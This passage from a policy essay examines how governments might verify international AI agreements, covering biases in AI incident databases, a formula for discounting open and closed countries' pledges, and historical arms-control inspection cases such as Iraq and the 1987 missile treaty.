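Databases of AI incidents already have this problem. *From Incidents to Insights (2025)* warns that the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, draws almost exclusively on English-language media, and that such collections usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents happen. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring (2026)* describes a series of filters. Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. Biases multiply across these filters, so if an American incident had an 80% chance of passing each of the four and a Chinese one a 50% chance, the American incident would be more than six times as likely to appear.

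American companies dominate the count of AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count? (2026)*, which compares incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, finds that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet. A Chinese official who used an incident database to rank countries would place the United States far below China, partly because American incidents are more likely to be reported in English.

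Governments can also raise *a* on purpose. From 1949 the Soviet Union accused the United States of using germ weapons around the world, most famously in the Korean War, and Leitenberg calls all of these accusations fabrications. The FBI spread a false report about its own government, telling Moscow that Washington was secretly keeping its germ weapons. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a book that suggests stories like this one may have fuelled the Soviet programme, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that they did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

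### Distrust on both sides

Silence in the American press can reassure Chinese officials only if they believe the press would report a broken pledge. They may doubt this, since editors in their own system take instructions. They could also point out that The New York Times held its surveillance story for a year at the White House's request.

If Beijing therefore assigns the United States the closed country's miss rate of 90%, the open country's discount at *s* = 10% rises from 8.4% to 21.7%, because it has weak control over its companies and gets no credit for its openness. Washington may be just as sceptical of Beijing's control over Chinese companies, especially after the police data affair. If Washington credits Beijing with preventing only half of company evasion, the closed country's discount is also 21.7%, because its secrecy still counts against it.

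Small changes in the guesses can also reverse the ranking. At *s* = 10%, the open country looks safer only if its miss rate is below about 43%. If command prevents 70% rather than 90% of evasion in the closed country, that country's discount rises from 11.6% to 16.6%. Nobody can measure any of these inputs well enough to treat a difference of three percentage points as a finding.

The method is more useful for locating a disagreement. Two officials who both distrust another government's pledge may discover that one doubts its intentions while the other doubts its control over its companies. More inspections at military sites would address the first doubt, and help with tracing chips might address the second.

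### Why governments refuse monitoring

Letting the other side monitor compliance is the easiest way to reduce both discounts, yet governments often refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other monitors it. An agreement requires monitoring good enough that secret arming isn't worth the risk of being caught. But the monitoring must not reveal so much about the monitored state's other weaknesses that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own arms.

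More intrusive monitoring deters cheating better but is harder for the monitored state to accept safely. If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the most that state can safely accept, no agreement is possible. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, by increasing monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

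Openness affects the second condition. In a country where newspapers already report on military and economic affairs and civilian companies own the relevant sites, inspectors will learn little that outsiders don't know. A closed government has more to lose from inspection, because it may have to reveal corruption, dissent in the army or a weaker economy than it admits to. But it also has more credibility to gain. In the earlier example, external monitoring cuts the closed country's discount by nine percentage points and the open country's by less than seven.

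Democracies also refuse inspections. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to protect it. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Openness can also reveal information unrelated to compliance. Leitenberg reports that the Pentagon carelessly published technical details of its small germ bombs in 1962 and 1972, and that the Soviet Union apparently obtained and copied them.

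Iraq is the example where a rival's misreading of a refusal had the worst consequences. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at his palaces and at the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to see that office because it had been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide.

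Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt. The officials also had no direct evidence of current programmes, but intelligence analysts considered Iraq so good at concealment that they did not expect to find such evidence. This amounts to setting *m* close to 1 in the discount formula. A rival then learns nothing from silence and keeps its earlier belief.

How much a refusal to admit inspectors should raise suspicion depends on how likely a compliant government is to refuse too. The closed country starts with a 12.7% chance of being in breach. If 95% of governments in breach would turn inspectors away, but only 10% of compliant ones would, a refusal raises that chance to 58%. If instead 70% of compliant ones would refuse, it rises to only about 16%. Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier could presume a violation when a government won't cooperate, as inspectors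 sometimes do with nuclear programmes. That presumption would be reasonable for a commercial data centre but much less so for an army's command network, which hardly any state would open.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but note that false alarms make agreements harder to sustain, because a state might keep its promise and still be punished. Openness therefore has another disadvantage for a democracy if its noisy press keeps giving a rival excuses to retaliate.

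### Smaller windows

Governments have sometimes avoided this problem by revealing less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, then decided that it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without disclosing technical details of the permitted ones. American officials knew that Moscow could still hide some violations, but they judged that the inspections would catch enough.

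Baker and colleagues want something similar for AI, with devices that check how a company has used its chips without exposing its models, data or code. These devices need much more research, and they would help least where it is least clear how much to discount a pledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes lack of political will and the loss of secrecy as likely to be large barriers to inspecting military production sites. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring sensitive sites more lightly to make an agreement easier to accept. That might well persuade governments to sign, but a government planning to cheat would know to use those sites.

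*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma governments face when a technology has both military and civilian uses. They want to restrain the weapon without losing the civilian benefits. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors also have to look more closely, and may learn other secrets. A neutral inspector could reduce that risk by reporting only whether a country was complying, provided both sides trusted it not to pass on anything else. Saddam's experience with infiltrated inspection teams suggests that such trust is hard to establish.

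*Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (New Books Network, 2026) summarises her later argument that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. If so, the 2028 American election could threaten existing promises but also make better ones possible.

The choice of what to limit matters as much as the method of inspection. Between the wars the great powers managed to restrict battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could watch it without inspectors entering the shipyard. A limit on very large new data centres would have some of the same advantages, since building them takes land, power lines and months of construction. A promise to keep a human in the decision to fire would have none of them, because an army could break it with a software update.
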